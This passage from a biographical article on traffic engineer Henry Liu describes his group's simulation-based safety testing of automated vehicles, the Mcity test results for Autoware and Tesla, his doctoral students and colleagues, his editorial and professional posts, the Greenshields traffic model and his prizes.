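The 2023 work mainly varied the road layout and the movement of other road users. The method could also cover weather, according to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*.

### How good is the simulated traffic?

The main objection to the method is that the weighting corrects for the danger the program adds on purpose but can't correct a mistake in the model of normal driving. If real drivers in the example cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the car's true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulated trips won't reveal the error.

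The group addressed this in another 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, led by Xintao Yan, on simulated traffic that reproduces the statistics of real traffic, including crashes. The group's current version of the simulation also models human error. At each step, every simulated driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead the driver to cut in dangerously or run a red light. The researchers adjust the error probabilities and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles the official records.

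Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the result with the Michigan crash data in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 on the real roads. The two rates are very close, but the researchers had tuned the model to crash statistics, so some of the agreement is built in, as it was with the queue model on Adams Road. They had no real measurements of traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

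I would also expect robotaxis to change how people drive around them, which crash records from 2016 to 2021 could hardly show.

### A driving test for automated vehicles

Mcity turned this research into a proposed test for Level 4 vehicles, which can handle most driving situations without a human. By February 2025, Michigan Engineering was describing the test, called the Mcity Safety Assessment Program, as a possible blueprint for a national standard. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), published that May, reports a first full trial, and the two-part paper of October 2026 revises it.

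The first part resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. For the cut-in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from a public dataset and graded each possible case by how hard the automated car would have to brake. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the human drivers used. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

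A pass comes with a stated level of confidence, based on the assumption that a car that handles one case will very probably handle similar ones. The second part of the test is meant to find failures that nobody thought to look for. It puts the car through whole trips in the altered traffic and estimates its crash rate with the weighting method.

The group tried both parts on Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use. It passed six of the 14 skills in both versions of the study, but not the same six:

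| Skill | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a car that cuts in | Failed | Passed |
| Responding to a car drifting over from a lane in the same direction | Failed | Passed |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | Passed | Failed |
| Merging into a roundabout | Passed | Failed |

The researchers changed the number of cases for three of these skills, which may explain some of the reversals, but the roundabout test had 40 cases both times. A pass or fail on one skill therefore seems less reliable than the unchanged total suggests.

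In the second part, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity. The estimated crash rate was one per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is a research system, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its result may not match those of commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The laps also exposed specific faults. Autoware got stuck when it tried to steer around a car that had edged into a small roundabout at one particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the group reported it. The fault appeared only at that exact position, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that a car will handle similar cases alike.

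On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten test cases. In five, a dummy car turned left across its path, and in the other five, a child-sized dummy crossed the road outside a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms carried the dummies so that the Tesla could hit them safely. The tests showed that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, but ten cases at about 20 miles per hour provide very little evidence of how safe the car is.

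The group has also begun using dangerous simulated traffic to train driving software. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a system to fix one failure causes another. A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found that training on both near misses and crashes worked better than training on crashes alone. Near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and they include examples of a car avoiding a crash. Michigan Engineering reported a 90% improvement in safety performance at Mcity, but did not say what it measured.

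In June 2025 Liu and McGuire argued in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that automated vehicles should have to pass a driving test, and called for federal testing guidelines. On 11 February 2026 Liu asked a House subcommittee to fund research towards a national safety framework and offered Mcity's programme as a blueprint. He said this research would produce evidence but would not itself regulate the technology.

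No company or regulator appears to have adopted the test. Liu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that a systematic testing programme, particularly one run by third parties, "remains absent", though Waymo had opened its robotaxis to the public in ten US cities by early that year.

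## Students, journals, professional posts and honours

Many of the papers on traffic signals and vehicle testing have one of Liu's younger colleagues as first author. Some of these colleagues were his doctoral students, while others had earned their doctorates elsewhere and joined his group as visitors, postdoctoral researchers or staff scientists.

### Doctoral students at Minnesota

Wenteng Ma, who worked on the queue estimates for France Avenue, completed a doctorate under Liu in August 2008. In the thesis, Ma thanked Liu for five years of advice. Liu had been at Minnesota only since 2005, so the two probably began working together while Liu was still at Utah State.

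Heng Hu, also advised by Liu, finished in December 2013. In *Improving traffic signal performance using high-resolution data*, Hu (2013) used the SMART-SIGNAL records to address a problem in coordinating lights that respond to traffic. When few cars are waiting on a side street, its green ends early and the main road gets the spare seconds. If the main road's green is due at second 40 of the cycle but starts at second 28, cars set off 12 seconds early and may reach the next light while it is still red, even though the planned offset is correct.

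Hu used the records to work out how often the green started at each moment, then chose offsets that worked well across those start times and several levels of traffic. In a field trial, these offsets significantly reduced delay in the main direction without making the opposite direction worse.

The thesis also covers roads with more traffic than their green time can serve. Hu's procedure makes two passes along an overloaded route. The forward pass lengthens green phases so that more cars get through. Where there isn't enough green time for that, the backward pass holds cars back at some junctions so that queues don't spill into others. Hu tested this procedure only in simulation, on a model of streets in Pasadena.

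Hu, Wu and Liu turned that procedure into a journal article, *Managing oversaturated signalized arterials*. Xinkai Wu had also co-written the 2008 France Avenue report with Liu and others. The article's affiliations are Minnesota and California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, so Wu had presumably moved to Pomona by then. Beihang University in Beijing includes the article in its research portal, which suggests that Wu later moved there. The joint work places Wu in Liu's team but doesn't establish that Liu supervised Wu's doctorate.

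The same caution applies to Jianfeng Zheng, Liu's co-author on the 2014 signal-timing report and the 2017 paper on traffic volumes, and co-inventor on the 2019 patent.

### Xuan Di and drivers who don't bother to switch

Xuan (Sharon) Di earned a doctorate at Minnesota in 2014 with Liu as adviser, according to Di's CV (2025). Di then moved to Michigan in the same year as Liu and spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at UMTRI. Columbia University appointed Di assistant professor in 2016 and associate professor in 2021.

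Di's thesis was about how drivers choose routes, which Liu's group had studied after the I-35W bridge collapse. The usual model assumes that drivers change route whenever another one is faster, so traffic settles when every route in use takes the same time. In Di's version, drivers switch only if the time saved exceeds a threshold called their indifference band.

Suppose 1,500 cars choose between two routes. Route A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and route B takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. In the usual model, 1,000 cars take A and 500 take B, and both trips last 20 minutes. If drivers ignore savings of up to two minutes, traffic can settle with anywhere from 900 to 1,100 cars on A. With 900, A takes 19 minutes and B takes 21, so drivers on B don't switch because they would save no more than two minutes.

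A forecast from this model gives a range of possible traffic patterns, and which one emerges can depend on drivers' earlier habits. This could help explain why some commuters would keep taking their detour after a new bridge opened.

Di's CV lists 14 journal papers with Liu, published between 2010 and 2019. They apply the idea to road tolls and other subjects, and later ones deal with ride-sharing. Di has since moved towards machine learning and game theory, but still works on some subjects close to Liu's. In 2022 Di's group published a method for controlling signals with data from connected vehicles, and a federal grant that began in 2025 supports work on rare events in digital twins.

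### Shuo Feng

Shuo Feng, first author of the 2021 and 2023 papers on testing automated vehicles, took his doctorate at Tsinghua University under Yi Zhang. He can be mistaken for Liu's student because he spent about half of his doctoral studies at Michigan. His Tsinghua faculty page, *封硕*, lists him as a doctoral student in the university's automation department from 2014 to 2019, a visiting student at Michigan from 2017 to 2019, a postdoctoral researcher there from 2019 to 2021, and an assistant research scientist there from 2021 to 2022. CCAT's *Shuo Feng* places the postdoctoral post in the civil engineering department and the later staff post at UMTRI. Liu was on leave at DiDi for most of Feng's time as a visiting student.

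Feng returned to Tsinghua as an assistant professor in 2022 and became an associate professor in 2025. He is also deputy director of the university's Institute of Systems Engineering. He now extends the "curse of rarity" beyond cars to other machines that act in the physical world, including humanoid robots, for which useful examples of danger are also scarce.

Feng and Liu continued to work together after the move. Feng's publication list includes 13 papers with Liu, seven of them from 2023 or later. Xintao Yan co-authored seven of the 13 and Haowei Sun eight, so the testing research came from a fairly stable team.

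Feng's own prizes include the 2020 best dissertation award from the IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Society, an engineers' association, for his doctoral thesis at Tsinghua. In 2024 he received the Damo Academy's Green Orange Award, a Chinese prize for young scientists, and a place on the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review*'s list of innovators under 35.

### Others at Michigan

Yiheng Feng, who co-authored several of the testing papers, wasn't Liu's doctoral student either. He took a master's degree at Minnesota in 2011, while Liu taught there, but earned his doctorate at the University of Arizona in 2015, according to *Yiheng Feng*, a profile from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre. He was an assistant research scientist at UMTRI from 2017 to 2020.

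CCAT's profile of Liu lists projects that he and Yiheng Feng co-led on both of the group's main subjects. One was about controlling traffic with data from a small share of vehicles, and others developed the group's track tests with virtual traffic, known as "augmented reality" testing. Feng is now an assistant professor at Purdue and, according to CCAT's *Yiheng Feng*, assistant director of the university's Center for Road Safety.

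Xingmin Wang and Zachary Jerome, listed first and second on the Birmingham signal study, both earned doctorates at Michigan. Wang (2024) names Liu as his adviser and dates the thesis defence to August 2023, six months before the study appeared in *Nature Communications*. Wang then stayed in the laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher. He had studied automotive engineering at Tsinghua, as Liu had 25 years earlier.

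In August 2025, Jerome defended a thesis on managing signal timing with vehicle trajectories. The University of Michigan names him and Liu as leaders of the Oakland County project, and he is also Liu's business partner in Connected Traffic Intelligence.

The laboratory also recruited people from outside transport engineering. Michigan Traffic Lab's *faculty and staff* list, from between 2023 and early 2025, includes six researchers with doctorates besides Liu. Five had at least one degree from Tsinghua. Only Wang's doctorate was in civil engineering, the department where Ma, Hu and Di had all trained at Minnesota. The others came mainly from mechanical, automotive and electrical engineering, which fits the group's shift from traffic lights towards vehicles.

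The list also includes Sean Shen, the laboratory's managing director, who had worked on Safety Pilot and on Ann Arbor's connected intersections.

### Journals

Liu is managing editor of the *Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems* and has been an associate editor of *Transportation Research Part C*, which covers new transport technology. An associate editor usually chooses a manuscript's reviewers, weighs their reports and recommends whether to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. The editor-in-chief normally makes the final decision. A managing editor's duties vary more between journals. Some managing editors mainly keep manuscripts moving through review, while others also decide which papers to publish.

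An undated biography on a Rutgers University site gives Liu both titles. It includes his move to Michigan in 2014 but not CCAT, which he directed from 2016, so it was probably written between those years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Dr. Henry Liu*, from 2022 or 2023, and the University of California, Davis, biography, from 2025 or later, still list him as managing editor. He has therefore probably held that post for about ten years.

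His current position at *Part C* is less clear. CCAT's profile of him, updated after he took over UMTRI in March 2025, lists him as "an editor". This is probably a loose description of his associate editorship, and it is not evidence that he was ever editor-in-chief.

Liu has also published in both journals. For example, the 2017 paper on estimating traffic volumes appeared in *Part C*, and a 2019 paper with Di on ride-sharing appeared in the *Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems*. Academic editors often publish in journals they edit, and the journals normally assign an editor's own manuscript to a colleague.

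The Rutgers biography also lists Liu as a member of the editorial boards of *Transportation Research Part B*, *Networks and Spatial Economics*, *Transportmetrica B* and the Institution of Engineering and Technology's journal on intelligent transport systems.

### Professional posts

The Davis biography lists Liu as vice president for educational activities of the IEEE Intelligent Transportation Systems Society, a group of engineers and researchers. It also lists him as a board member of ITS America, an association that promotes transport technology and whose members include public agencies, companies and universities. He held both posts in 2025 or later, but the dates of his terms are uncertain.

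According to other biographical accounts, Liu has also served on the IEEE society's board of governors and the board of the American Center for Mobility, the test site in Ypsilanti. The evidence for these two posts is weaker because it does not come from the organisations themselves.

### The Greenshields professorship

Michigan appointed Liu the Bruce D. Greenshields Collegiate Professor of Engineering from 1 September 2023 to 31 August 2028. In its announcement, Mcity (2023) credited him with substantial contributions to the civil engineering department's programme in Next Generation Transportation Systems. Yafeng Yin, the department's chair and Liu's partner on several CCAT projects, received a different named professorship for the same period.

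Greenshields was a Michigan graduate who taught at the university from 1956 until he retired in 1966. He is best known for work he did in the 1930s, when he photographed traffic to measure how speed falls as a road fills up. He described the relationship with a straight line:

speed = free speed × (1 − density ÷ jam density)

flow = density × speed

Density is the number of cars on a mile of lane, and jam density is the density at which traffic stops. If each stopped car takes up 30 feet, as on France Avenue, jam density is 176 cars per mile. With a free speed of 40 miles per hour, the equations give:

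| Density, cars per mile | Speed, miles per hour | Flow, cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 30 | 1,320 |
| 88 | 20 | 1,760 |
| 132 | 10 | 1,320 |
| 176 | 0 | 0 |

Flow peaks at half the jam density, and beyond that point more cars on the road mean fewer getting through. A count of 1,320 cars an hour alone can't show whether a road is moving well or badly congested, because either could produce it. Later measurements showed that real traffic doesn't follow a straight line exactly, but engineers still learn the model as a first approximation.

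### Prizes

The 2021 paper that introduced the group's method of testing cars in deliberately dangerous traffic won a prize from INFORMS, a society for operations research. CCAT identifies the awarding body as its Transportation Science and Logistics society, and Tsinghua University links the award to this paper. Feng and Liu share the honour with three co-authors. (CCAT calls it a "best paper" award, while Tsinghua's list of publications has "outstanding paper".)

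Jerome and a colleague, Zihao Wang, also won first place in a 2024 student poster competition with the Birmingham signal study. CCAT ran the competition, so the award is weaker evidence of the work's standing outside Liu's own organisations.

In January 2025 the University of Michigan announced that a team led by Liu had won $750,000, a "Tier 1" award in Stage 1B of the US Department of Transportation's Intersection Safety Challenge. The department set up the competition to encourage systems that use artificial intelligence and other new technology to make junctions safer. Liu was also doing related research with Rusheng Zhang, a scientist in his laboratory, including one CCAT project on video analysis and connected vehicles and another on detecting road users in three dimensions at accident-prone places.

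Some biographies also call Liu a "DiDi Fellow" from 2017 to 2019. He worked for DiDi as chief scientist in those years, so the fellowship was probably a staff rank that came with the job.
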